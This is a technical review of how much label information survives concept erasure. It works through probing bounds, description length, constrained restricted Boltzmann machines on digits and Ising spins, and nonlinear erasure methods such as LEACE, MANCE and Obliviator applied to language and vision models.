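Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee for the held-out bound. If the classifier never assigns a probability below 0.001, its loss varies over a range of about 10 bits, and with 2,000 held-out examples the margin is 0.34 bits at 99 percent confidence. A measured value of 0.95 bits would then guarantee at least 0.61 bits. The guarantee of Xu and colleagues is for usable information measured on the training data itself, so it must also allow for overfitting. With 12,700 examples, the same minimum probability and 90 percent confidence, one of its two terms is already 0.43 bits, and the other grows with the complexity of the family. A held-out test is therefore more informative for a one-bit label.

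### Description length

A classifier's final score doesn't indicate how many examples it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured this by asking how many bits it would take to send all the labels to someone who already has the representations. In their online code, also called a prequential code, the sender transmits the first t₁ labels without compression. Both sides then train the same classifier on those labels, and the sender uses its probabilities to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the end. For K classes, the total length is

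L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ Q_i(labels in block i + 1),

where Q_i is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. This is closely related to the area under the learning curve. It also never scores a classifier on labels that it has trained on. The average saving per label, compared with the label's entropy, is again at most the mutual information.

Suppose 1,600 balanced two-class labels are sent in blocks that end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. With one representation, a classifier trained on 100 labels has a loss of 0.1 bits per label, so the total is 100 + 0.1 × 1,500 = 250 bits. With another, the classifier needs 800 labels to do better than chance, after which its loss is also 0.1 bits per label, so the total is 800 + 0.1 × 800 = 880 bits. Both classifiers end with the same loss, but the label is much harder to learn from the second representation.

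This makes description length suit constraints that hide a label without removing it. Quirke and Belrose used it in experiments on erased images, and *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) used it to measure how much demographic information remained after adversarial training. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues varied the size of their classifiers but not the number of labelled examples used to train them, so their curves do not show whether the linear constraint also makes the label slower to learn.

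Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which transmits the classifier's weights explicitly, and reached the same conclusions as with the online code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) prefers the online code, citing Blier and Ollivier's finding that it gives much shorter code lengths for neural networks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which develops measures of information for observers with limited computing power, gives another reason to avoid sending a model separately: the length of the model's description depends on an arbitrary choice of code. The online code avoids that choice, although its result still depends on the type of classifier and how it is trained.

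### Control tasks

Another way to judge a probe is to test it on random labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and recommended probes with high selectivity.

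Description length can distinguish real labels from random ones when accuracy does not. Voita and Titov trained probes on the lowest layer of ELMo, an older language model. Accuracy was 93.7 percent for real parts of speech and 96.3 percent for random ones, so selectivity was negative. But the online code took 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. On the next layer, it took 96,000 bits for the real labels and 515,000 for the random ones.

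Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate way to extract information. A lookup table of known words would solve the control task almost perfectly. In their view, a probe that learns a task from a representation has shown that the information is there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5 percent accuracy on a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task. A representation that identifies each word contains everything a probe needs to look up that word's random tag.

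The held-out bound on mutual information already includes the simplest control. If each image received its own random label, memorising the training labels would not help with new images, and the expected bound would be zero or negative. The word-based control is different because the same words appear in the training and test sentences.

The protein data may have a similar problem, because related sequences resemble each other. If close relatives of a training sequence appear in the held-out set, a classifier could recognise the group and repeat its label without learning any general difference between bacteria and eukaryotes. Assigning one random label to each group of similar sequences would show how much of the score a classifier can obtain this way. Label information obtained by recognising groups would still count towards the mutual information, but it might be useless for classifying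 sequences from a new group.

Researchers still design controls for such shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. States from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To control for this, the paper trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had a higher area under the ROC curve than the controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. One could test for an erased digit label in the same way, by shuffling labels only among images with similar stroke thickness or slant.

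## What survived in the restricted Boltzmann machines

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues measured surviving label information most thoroughly on the handwritten digits. They made every pixel black or white and trained three RBMs on images of 0s and 1s, each with 784 visible and 400 hidden units. One had no constraint, one had the linear constraint on every hidden unit, and one had the quadratic constraint on every hidden unit. They then froze each RBM and trained classifiers of increasing width to predict the digit from the hidden-unit inputs. The paper plots the resulting lower bounds on mutual information as bars and describes them in words:

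| Constraint | Simplest classifiers | Wide classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly perfect accuracy | Bound levels off close to 1 bit |
| Linear | Unable to predict the digit | Maximum accuracy, bound close to 1 bit |
| Quadratic | Unable to predict the digit | Moderate accuracy, bound levels off well below 1 bit |

The standard training set has 5,923 images of 0s and 6,742 of 1s, so the label's entropy is 0.997 bits. A bound close to 1 bit therefore accounts for nearly all the label's information.

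The theorem implies that the linear probe fails under the linear constraint, but only an experiment could show whether the wide classifiers would succeed, because information can be present and still be too hard to learn from about 12,700 images. An ordinary network with enough hidden units did learn the digit, so the linear constraint would not hide it from anyone willing to train such a network.

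The wide classifiers probably relied largely on differences in how the two digits vary. Handwritten 1s differ from each other mainly in slant, while 0s also differ in width and roundness. The linear constraint leaves these differences in place. The bound fell sharply under the quadratic constraint, which targets them.

### How much the quadratic constraint erased

The researchers conclude that quadratic constraints "erase a sizable part of the information about the labels", but a drop in a lower bound on that information cannot establish this by itself. If the 400 inputs still identify each image, they still contain all 0.997 bits of label information, and the bound fell only because the classifiers could no longer extract it.

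The comparison with the linear model supports the narrower claim that the quadratic constraint made the digit much harder for this kind of network to recover. The same kinds of classifier, trained in the same way, recovered nearly everything from the linearly constrained inputs, so they were not simply too weak to recognise digits. Under the quadratic constraint, making them wider eventually stopped helping.

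A shortage of labelled images might explain the plateau, but the researchers do not report how well the classifiers fitted their training images. If the wide networks fitted them perfectly and failed on new ones, more labelled images might raise the bound. If they also did poorly on the training images, the problem would be the networks, their training or the inputs.

The scale of the inputs could also matter. Training may have reduced the quadratic penalty partly by shrinking the weights, which would make the inputs smaller. A network can take longer to learn from smaller inputs, and the supplement does not mention rescaling them.

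It is also unclear whether the loss was specific to the label. The RBM with the quadratic constraint generated worse images than the one with the linear constraint, so its inputs may have become less informative about everything. The study did not test this, but one could train the same classifiers to predict the slant or thickness of the strokes. If they succeeded at that but failed to predict the digit, the constraint would have acted selectively.

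The study did not test larger classifiers or other architectures. The paper does not describe training several RBMs from different random starting weights, so it is hard to judge how much the plateau would vary between runs.

### Recovering the majority direction of spins

The Ising model is a useful second case because physicists know its true distribution. Each spin v_i is +1 or −1, and a configuration has energy

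E(v) = −Σ_(ij) v_i v_j,

where the sum covers pairs of neighbours. Its probability is proportional to e^(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. The magnetisation m is the average of |Σ_i v_i|/N, the size of the majority as a share of the grid. On an infinite grid it is zero below β ≈ 0.44 and positive above it.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues generated up to a million configurations at each of several temperatures between β = 0.35 and β = 0.5, on grids of 32 by 32 and 64 by 64. Their RBMs had hidden units of ±1 and no biases, so each model assigned the same probability to a configuration and to its copy with every sign flipped.

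Since q⁽²⁾ is zero for the spins, the quadratic constraint here uses the matrix Q introduced earlier, which the researchers derived by adding a weak external field. Let S = Σ_k v_k, and let h be the strength of the field in units of the temperature. To first order, the field changes the average of any quantity f by h⟨f S⟩, because ⟨S⟩ is zero without it. With u = 1 for an up majority and 0 for a down majority, this gives

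- ⟨u⟩ = ½ + (h/2)⟨|S|⟩,
- ⟨u v_i v_j⟩ = ½⟨v_i v_j⟩ + (h/2)⟨|S| v_i v_j⟩,

while ⟨v_i v_j⟩ stays the same. Substituting these into the definition of q⁽²⁾ gives (h/2)Q. The field only sets the overall scale, so one can drop it and constrain the weights with Q.

With this constraint on every hidden unit, classifiers predicted the majority less well than they did from the unconstrained RBM. But at low temperatures, their area under the ROC curve was still above the chance level of 0.5. Each reported area is the highest among classifiers of varying complexity at that temperature. The digit results are in bits, so they are not directly comparable with these areas.

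A classifier can still identify the majority from the inputs after the linear constraint has forced every unit's weights to sum to zero. For example, a unit might take one spin and subtract the average of its four neighbours. When most spins point up, its input is often zero, but an isolated down spin gives −2. When most point down, an isolated up spin gives +2. If 90 percent of the spins pointed up independently of each other, the input would average 0 and its cube would average −0.54. With 90 percent pointing down, the input would still average 0, but its cube would average +0.54. A classifier that combined the cubes from many such units could identify the majority very reliably.

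The constraint based on Q excludes this unit, because its input varies less when the majority is larger. Other combinations of weights could still leave a similar signal. The researchers suggest that the classifiers used higher-order correlations, such as the Binder cumulant, which is computed from the second and fourth powers of the magnetisation. Even powers are the same for up and down majorities, so the Binder cumulant can't identify the direction on its own. The classifiers must have used features that change sign when every spin flips, such as products of three inputs. If the models did not also obey the linear constraint, a remaining difference between the class means could have contributed too.

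### Magnetisation and heat capacity of generated spins

Generated samples provide evidence of another kind, since they come from the RBM itself and do not depend on any classifier. For the spins, the researchers compared the samples' magnetisation and heat capacity with the true values. The heat capacity,

C = (β²/N)(⟨E²⟩ − ⟨E⟩²),

measures how much the energy fluctuates, and it peaks near the transition.

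The unconstrained RBM reproduced both quantities. With the linear constraint on every hidden unit, the generated configurations had no magnetisation at any temperature. Since m is an average of absolute values, up and down spins must have nearly balanced within each configuration. Yet the heat capacity and the susceptibility, which measures fluctuations in the magnetisation, still peaked near the transition, so the model had kept much of the structure in how spins vary together.

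With the quadratic constraint, the magnetisation was again zero and both peaks disappeared. The heat capacity rose gently with β and was close to the true values at the two ends of the range. This suggests that the spins were still correlated, because independent spins would give C = 2β², which is 0.25 at β = 0.35 and 0.50 at β = 0.5. The exact solution for an infinite grid gives 0.48 and 0.72 at the same two points.

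The missing peak shows that the quadratic constraint changed the model far more than the linear one did, but the change need not be specific to the majority. Every diagonal entry of Q is zero, because v_i² is always 1, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. The direction with equal weights on all spins has a positive eigenvalue, so the others have a negative sum. If all the others were negative, the limit on dimensions derived earlier would allow the weights to span only one dimension out of 4,096 on the larger grid. The study does not report the eigenvalues of Q, and its penalty enforced the constraint only approximately. Still, the model may have lost the peak because it had too little freedom left to represent how spins vary together.

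Samples also can't show how much label information remains in the hidden-unit inputs. An RBM may never generate a configuration with a clear majority, but when it receives a real one, those inputs can still reveal which way most spins point. The difference is clearest with the linear constraint, which eliminates the majority from the samples, although the inputs can retain its direction, as the isolated-spin example shows.

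### The effective energy of the linearly constrained model

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues used a heuristic argument to explain how a model can lose its magnetisation and keep the peak in its heat capacity. Summing over hidden units of ±1 with no biases gives

log P(v) = Σ_μ log cosh I_μ(v) + constant.

The argument starts from an RBM in which one hidden unit is exempt from the linear constraint. After training, this unit had almost the same weight w* on every spin, and the RBM reproduced the Ising statistics well. For large x, log cosh x is approximately |x| minus a constant, so

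log P(v) ≈ Σ_constrained log cosh I_μ(v) + w*|Σ_i v_i| + constant.

Since this RBM approximates the Ising model, the left-hand side is approximately βΣ_(ij) v_i v_j plus a constant. The researchers then assume that the sum over constrained units is the log-probability that a fully constrained RBM would learn. Solving for that sum and dividing by −β gives the energy of the fully constrained model:

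E_constr(v) ≈ −Σ_(ij) v_i v_j + (w*/β)|Σ_i v_i|.

The first term is the original energy, which favours agreement between neighbours. The second penalises any majority, up or down.

To estimate w*, the researchers considered the average force on a spin in a magnetised configuration. Its four neighbours pull it towards the majority with a strength of 4|m|, and the penalty pulls it back with a strength of w*/β. The two balance when

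w* = 4β|m|.

The weights of the exempt unit in the trained RBMs agreed well with this formula, apart from effects of the limited grid size.

At β = 0.5, the exact magnetisation of an infinite grid is 0.91, so w* is about 1.8. On a 64 by 64 grid, the configuration with every spin up has an Ising energy of −8,192, the lowest possible, but the penalty adds about 14,900, for a total of roughly 6,700. If the grid is instead split into two equal bands, one up and one down, the two boundaries raise the Ising energy by only 256, to −7,936, and there is no penalty. Large patches of aligned spins that cancel each other out are therefore much more likely under the constrained model, which explains why neighbouring spins remain correlated without an overall majority.

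The assumption about the constrained units is the least certain step. In the RBM with an exempt unit, the constrained units learn alongside a unit that can represent the majority, so they don't have to. In a fully constrained RBM, they have to fit the data without an exempt unit, so they may learn different weights. The agreement for w* does not test this assumption, because the measured values came from the RBMs with an exempt unit.

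The fully constrained RBM's log-likelihoods for real configurations correlated poorly with the Ising energy. This is at least consistent with the effective energy, since an extra term in the model's energy would be expected to weaken the correlation. Comparing the log-likelihoods with E_constr would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report that comparison.

### Blurred digits and black and white zeros

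To generate digits, the researchers started Gibbs sampling from a real 0 or 1 and saved an image every 64 steps until they had 16. The unconstrained RBM very rarely switched from one digit to the other. The RBM with the linear constraint produced blurred mixtures of 0s and 1s, and the one with the quadratic constraint produced even lower-quality images.

The researchers compare the blurred digits to the spin configurations without a majority. In both cases the data form two widely separated groups, and the constrained model generates samples in between. The linear constraint makes such samples likely because no hidden unit responds to an image's component along q⁽¹⁾. The visible units' biases can't make up for this, because they can't make many pixels all match a 0 in one image and all match a 1 in the next.

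The researchers tested whether a fully constrained RBM can still represent the shape of a digit, since blurring might suggest that it cannot. They took the 0s from MNIST, added a copy of each with black and white reversed, and used the background colour as the label, so that the label was separate from the shape. They trained an RBM on these images with the linear constraint on every hidden unit.

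The generated images contained recognisable 0s in noisy backgrounds. It was hard to tell what colour the digit or the background was meant to be, but nearby pixels within a stroke tended to match. The model had lost the overall colour but preserved the shape through correlations between pixels.

This test is closely related to the Ising model. If black and white are −1 and +1, reversing the colours changes the sign of every pixel but leaves the product of any two pixels unchanged. The two classes therefore have opposite means but identical average products, so the linear constraint removes the difference in means without affecting the correlations that define the shape. The digits 0 and 1 are a harder case because the two classes differ in shape. The zeros show that a linearly constrained RBM can keep detailed structure unrelated to the label, but not that the blurred digits contain such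 structure. The researchers judged the images by eye.

### Faces and proteins

The fully constrained models of faces and proteins generated much more realistic data. For the faces, the researchers trained RBMs with 5,000 hidden units and applied the linear constraint separately for glasses and for smiling. The generated faces were recognisable but ambiguous. When the label was glasses, the eyes looked closed or darkened, and when it was smiling, the mouth was slightly open without a full smile.

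The researchers also measured each generated face's component along q⁽¹⁾ and found that the values clustered between those typical of the two classes. This confirms that the constraint affected the samples as intended, but it gives little evidence about label information in other directions, which a nonlinear classifier might use.

For the proteins, the linearly constrained RBM still generated diverse sequences that matched the natural ones in how strongly each site favours particular amino acids. The researchers predicted the sequences' structures with AlphaFold and compared them with natural structures using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Scores above 0.5 indicate significantly similar structures. Sequences from both the unconstrained and the constrained RBM scored above 0.7, so removing the difference between the average bacterial and average eukaryotic sequences did not stop the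 model from generating plausible members of the family.

The researchers attribute the contrast with the digits and spins to the distance between the classes. A face with a half-smile is still plausible, but an image halfway between a 0 and a 1 is not a plausible digit. The quality of the samples from the face and protein models is known, but the researchers did not report classifier results for these models' constrained inputs, so it is unclear how much label information survived.

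## What survives in language and vision models

Modern language and vision models compute their representations through many nonlinear layers rather than the single matrix product of an RBM, so a requirement on the representation no longer gives a simple equation for the weights. Researchers therefore usually erase labels without constraining weights. Some edit a trained network's activations, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer, while others edit images before training a network on them.

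The conditions on means and covariances also apply to these edits because they concern only the probe's inputs, regardless of whether constrained training or a later edit made the means and covariances equal. Experiments are needed to measure how well a larger network can still predict the label. Nonlinear recovery is an old finding, and He and colleagues cite work on it by Elazar and Goldberg from 2018 and *Null It Out* from 2020. More recent studies have tested stronger edits on many more models.

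### Thirteen language models

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased three concepts from the activations of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The concepts were sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a short biography, and the safety of a response. For each of the 39 combinations of model and concept, they took activations from the model's middle layer, edited them, and trained a new probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, to predict the concept.

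They compared three levels of erasure. LEACE makes the class means equal. Covariance matching then removes the two directions in which the covariance matrices of the two classes differ most. The full method, MANCE++, adds a nonlinear step. The table gives the new probe's accuracy in percent, averaged over the 13 models.

| Concept | Majority guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and covariance matching | After the full method |
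|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 |
| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 |

On average, the probe beat the majority guess by 18.6 points after LEACE, by 8.9 points after covariance matching, and by almost nothing after the full method. The first two results match the pattern on the handwritten digits, where a nonlinear classifier recovered the label after linear erasure and recovered less of it after quadratic erasure. But an accuracy of 73 percent on a balanced label guarantees only about 0.16 bits of information about the label, far less than the nearly full bit that remained after the linear constraint on the digits.

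Results varied greatly between concepts. In Mistral-7B, the probe still detected sycophancy with 92.0 percent accuracy after LEACE, but removing two more directions lowered its accuracy to 55.1 percent, the rate achieved by always guessing the majority class. Nearly all the information the probe used must have involved those two directions. For gender, the probe stayed 14.8 points above the majority rate on average.

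The remaining leakage could still come from differences in covariance rather than higher-order differences. The activations have between 896 and 5,376 dimensions, and covariance matching removes only two of them, so the class covariances can still differ in the rest. Avitan and colleagues report that removing three or more directions did not reduce the leakage further. This suggests that the next few directions held little that the probe could use, but small differences in variance across hundreds of directions could still add up.

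The nonlinear step runs for 60 rounds. Each round uses a network trained to predict the concept to find the direction in which moving each activation vector would change the network's prediction most. The method keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby unedited activations also vary, then moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. It trains a new network every eight rounds because the previous one may have missed some of the remaining information. The researchers assume that natural activations lie close to a curved, low-dimensional surface (a manifold) and that edits along it do less damage to other information.

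To test that idea, they ran a version that could move activations in any direction. It left the probe 10.0 points above the majority guess, and in 7 of the 39 settings it always lowered accuracy on a control task, such as predicting a person's profession, by more than five points. This version also used one step size for all activations instead of a separate one for each, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of following the manifold.

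### Why a majority-rate score is weak evidence

The RBM study used 36 classifiers, but Avitan and colleagues used only one size of probe, so their results can't show whether accuracy would rise again with a wider network. The erasure procedure trained against networks with 512 hidden units for 800 steps, while the final probe had 128 units and trained for at most 200 steps. A fairer test would use probes at least as strong as the networks used in erasure.

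One result shows that the probe could miss information. After LEACE, it predicted gender from the activations of Gemma-3-12B with 53.9 percent accuracy, exactly the majority rate. After covariance matching, its accuracy rose to 60.6 percent. Covariance matching only removes directions, so it cannot have added information about gender. The first probe could have ignored the same directions with suitable weights. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error is about one point, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the 6.7-point difference. The first probe had probably trained badly, and other majority-rate scores in the study could have the same cause.

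The choice of round also favours methods that work in many steps. The researchers scored every round on the test examples and, among the rounds that met the limit on control-task accuracy, reported the one closest to the majority guess. Picking the best of up to 60 noisy scores could make a true excess of one or two points look like zero, but it could not explain a fall from 8.9 points to zero. The nonlinear step therefore made the concepts harder for this kind of probe to recover.

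### Erasing every dependence that a kernel can detect

Another approach tries to remove all dependence between the representation and the label at once. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Let φ(x) be a list of features of the representation x, and ψ(u) a list of features of the label u. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between each feature in φ(x) and each feature in ψ(u).

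For a two-class label with ψ(u) = u, this reduces to the squared length of the vector that appeared in the kernel version of the linear constraint:

HSIC = |⟨u φ(x)⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨φ(x)⟩|² = p²(1 − p)²D²,

where p is the share of class 1 and D² is the squared distance between the classes' average features. Like D², the criterion detects any difference between the class distributions with a Gaussian kernel, but only a difference in means if φ(x) is x itself. In the exclusive-or example, where D² was about 0.75, HSIC is about 0.05 with the Gaussian kernel and zero with the linear one.

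Earlier kernel methods mapped the representation to a fixed list of features and erased the label linearly there. As Akbari and colleagues point out, this protects only against linear probes on those features. Their method, Obliviator, trains a network to produce a new representation z that minimises

HSIC(z, u) − τ₁HSIC(z, x) − τ₂HSIC(z, x′) − τ₃HSIC(z, y).

Here x is the original representation, x′ is the result of the previous round and y is the label of a task to preserve. The weights τ set how much each matters. If no task labels exist, the last term drops out. Between rounds, Obliviator looks for functions of z that correlate with x, x′ and y but not with u, and passes them to the next network as its starting point.

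Obliviator removes the unwanted label gradually, so each round gives a point on a curve that relates task performance to how much of the label a nonlinear probe can recover. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator kept higher task performance than the other methods at every level of erasure. It also preserved more task performance when they applied it to more capable language models, whose representations better separate task information from the unwanted label.

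In practice HSIC can miss relationships that aren't smooth, because it gives smooth ones more weight. In the earlier example, where the label is encoded in the product of 30 random signs, HSIC with a Gaussian kernel of any width is below one billionth, which no realistic sample could distinguish from zero. A tiny measured value therefore doesn't guarantee that the label is gone, although an exact value of zero would.

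Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object to a different use of HSIC, as a measure of how much useful information z preserves, because a high value partly reflects how well z suits the chosen kernel. Their method instead requires a second network to reconstruct x from z and the erased label. They report a better balance between erasure and task performance than Obliviator's, without using task labels. They still use HSIC to penalize dependence on the erased label, so the example of the 30 signs applies to their method too.

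### Coverage and rare attributes

Avitan and colleagues also compared their method, MANCE++, with Obliviator. They used activations of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, for the CelebA photographs. They erased each of the 40 attributes in turn and tested how well a probe could still predict the five other attributes most correlated with the erased one. Obliviator kept the average loss of accuracy on those five to one point or less for only 2 of the 40 erased attributes, while MANCE++ did so for 19. When the limit was ten points, Obliviator met it for 34 attributes and MANCE++ for all 40.

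Obliviator's average leakage on these photographs was zero at every limit, but the average covers only the attributes for which it met the limit, so it excludes those hardest to separate from the others. The evidence from the language models is less clear because the paper's tables are inconsistent. One table shows only 13 of the 39 settings within the five-point limit. Another shows all 39 within it, with the probe at the majority rate in 13 and 4.0 points above that rate on average. If the second table is correct, Obliviator met the limit in every setting but often left some of the concept behind.

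When an attribute is rare, accuracy can also make erasure look more complete than it is. Suppose 5 percent of people have an attribute, and a probe's scores are normally distributed in both groups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.88. Even with the best threshold, the probe would beat the majority guess by only about 0.4 percentage points. The study counts accuracy within half a point of the majority guess as "at chance", so it would count this attribute as erased.

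Two studies of the same photographs give very different impressions of how much LEACE removes, perhaps partly because they trained and scored their probes differently. In Avitan and colleagues' tests, LEACE alone brought the probe's accuracy down to the majority rate for 16 of the 40 attributes. When He and colleagues applied LEACE to activations from CLIP and three other vision models, nonlinear probes still reached average areas under the curve of 0.863 to 0.903. They trained their probes on roughly 23,000 photographs, while Avitan and colleagues used 1,200. A probe trained on few examples and scored by accuracy can easily miss a rare attribute that a better-trained probe ranks well.

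### Leakage within task classes

Two studies from October and November 2026 examined a kind of leakage that a probe run on all the data together can miss. It arises when the erased label is statistically linked to a task label that the representation is supposed to keep. Even if the erased classes have equal means over the whole population, their means can differ among examples with the same task label.

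For example, let t be a balanced 0-or-1 task label. Suppose u is 1 for 80 percent of examples with t = 1 and for 20 percent of those with t = 0. Let the representation be the single number

x = t − 0.6u.

Among examples with u = 1, the average of t is 0.8, so the average of x is 0.2. Among examples with u = 0, the averages of t and x are both 0.2. The average of x is the same in both groups, so the representation is linearly guarded. But within either task class, x is 0.6 lower when u is 1, so anyone who knows t can determine u exactly from x.

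He and colleagues show that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable under common conditions. Let q be the share of examples with t = 1. For each task class, let ρ be the share with u = 1, μ the mean representation and c the covariance between the representation and u, with a subscript for the value of t. Then

Cov(x, u) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

LEACE makes the left side zero on the data used to fit it. If u is associated with the task and the task classes still have different means, the last term on the right isn't zero. The terms with c₀ and c₁ must cancel it, so the label has to correlate with the representation within at least one task class. A linear probe trained only on that class can use the correlation. The same argument applies to a fully constrained RBM, since the linear constraint also makes the left side zero.

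He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They used activations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased label was whether the image showed a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88 percent of images with a tube and 11 percent of images without one.

After LEACE, the best probe predicted the tube with an area under the curve of 0.804. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886, but the edited activations still contained information about the tube that the diagnosis does not provide. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe reached 0.771, compared with 0.870 before erasure. Logistic regression reached 0.606, so much of the remaining information required a nonlinear probe.

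Part of that 0.606 comes from estimating the class means on different patients. To exclude this effect, the researchers also fitted LEACE to the same activations they probed. Logistic regression still reached 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other. They then changed the edit to remove c₀ and c₁ instead of the overall covariance, and the two areas fell to 0.502 and 0.483, close to chance. When they fitted this version to other patients, as in the main test, the best nonlinear probe still reached 0.767 within diagnosis groups, almost the same as after ordinary LEACE.

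The hospital evidence comes from a single pair of labels, and each test set contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. In the CelebA photographs, most of the 85 pairs of attributes were only weakly linked, and knowing the task label made little difference: areas under the curve averaged 0.860 to 0.900 within task classes, almost the same as in the whole population. Most of what remained there was ordinary nonlinear leakage.

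Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, added a similar test to their comparison of erasure methods. They trained a separate linear probe within each task class and used each test example's true task label to choose between the probes. The test suits their four datasets because the task label and the erased label agree for 88 to 95 percent of the training examples. One dataset has pictures in which water birds nearly always appear on water and land birds on land. If an edit makes the average representation equal for both backgrounds but leaves the two types of bird linearly separable, it must leave a linear trace of the background among birds of at least one type.

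### Training networks on edited images

All these tests probe representations from a trained model. Quirke and Belrose instead edited images and then trained whole networks to classify them, so each network acted as the probe. Their three datasets included CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They measured how hard the edited images were to learn with prequential description length, which is higher when a network needs more examples to predict the labels well.

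Their quadratic version of LEACE gives every class the same mean and covariance by applying a different map to each class:

x → A_u(x − m_u) + m̄.

The map subtracts the mean m_u of the image's class, stretches or shrinks the result with a matrix A_u, and adds a mean m̄ shared by all classes. Quirke and Belrose use optimal transport theory, which studies how to turn one distribution into another with the least movement, to find the shared covariance and the matrices that change the images least. In one dimension, A_u is the target standard deviation divided by the class's own, and the best target is the average of the classes' standard deviations, weighted by class frequency.

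They also tested two alternatives. The first, a label-free variant, applies LEACE and then removes, one at a time, the directions in which a class covariance differs most from the average. It applies the same map to every image but leaves some covariance differences in place. The second, a gradient-based method, adjusts the pixels directly until the class means and covariances nearly match, while penalizing large changes to the images.

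The paper's final table gives results for four types of network on CIFAR-10, after the researchers rescaled every pixel to zero mean and unit variance. The figures must be description lengths, although the caption describes them as increases in description length. The table has nonzero figures for unedited images, which cannot show an increase over themselves.

| Network | Unedited | LEACE | Label-free quadratic | Gradient-based quadratic | Quadratic LEACE |
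|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet, an early convolutional network | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2, an image transformer | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

Quirke and Belrose conclude that LEACE slows learning consistently and by about the same amount in every architecture. The results on rescaled images support the claim that it slows learning, but not that the effect is uniform. Description length rose by 19 percent for the perceptron, 17 percent for LeNet, 10 percent for Swin and only 2 percent for ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt increase is within the reported uncertainty, so this modern convolutional network evidently depends very little on the class means.

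Quadratic LEACE had much larger and less predictable effects. It raised the description length by 60 percent for the perceptron and 54 percent for LeNet, but cut it by two thirds for ConvNeXt, which the researchers call backfiring. For both modern architectures, ConvNeXt and Swin, the edited images were at first the hardest to learn, but after about 16 passes through the data, the loss suddenly fell below the level reached with unedited images. Swin still had a higher description length overall because of the early difficulty. Backfiring also occurred in simple networks, such as perceptrons with two or three layers on CIFARNet, another of the three datasets.

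### How an edit can add label information

Quadratic LEACE backfires because it uses each image's label to choose the map, which makes the edited image depend on the label in a new way. Pixel values normally lie in a fixed range, so the possible images form a box in pixel space. Quirke and Belrose explain that each map reshapes this box differently, and a network can learn to recognise the shapes.

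A pixel can carry information about the label even when its mean is the same in both classes. Suppose a pixel in class 0 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in class 1 it is 0 or 1 with probability ¼ each and 0.5 otherwise. Both classes have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.5 and about 0.35. If the classes are equally common, the pixel carries 0.31 bits about the label, less than the full 1 bit because 0 and 1 occur in both classes.

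Quadratic LEACE gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.43. It moves the values in class 0 to 0.07 and 0.93, and the outer values in class 1 to −0.10 and 1.10. The means and variances now match, so a quadratic probe can't gain anything from the pixel. But the classes no longer share any value, so the pixel identifies the class exactly. The edit has more than tripled the mutual information between them, to one bit.

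A linear edit can fail in the same way if it depends on the label. He and colleagues tested a published method for medical images that subtracts the average effect of the protected attribute from each patient's activations, using that patient's own label. Applied to a representation x = t in the earlier example, it would subtract 0.6 from every example with u = 1, giving t − 0.6u. This edited representation reveals u completely, although the original revealed nothing about u beyond what t does. On the chest X-rays, the method raised a nonlinear probe's area under the curve within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with unedited activations, depending on the model.

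The gradient-based edit also depends on each image's class, so it could in principle add label information. In Quirke and Belrose's experiments, no network appeared to use any information added this way.

Constraining an RBM's weights cannot make its hidden-unit inputs Wᵀv contain more label information than the data point v does. Labels enter training through the averages q⁽¹⁾ and q⁽²⁾, but the trained RBM applies the same weight matrix to every data point. Wᵀv therefore depends on the label only through v, and the bound follows from the data-processing inequality. The same is true of LEACE and the label-free quadratic variant, which each apply one fixed map to all the data.

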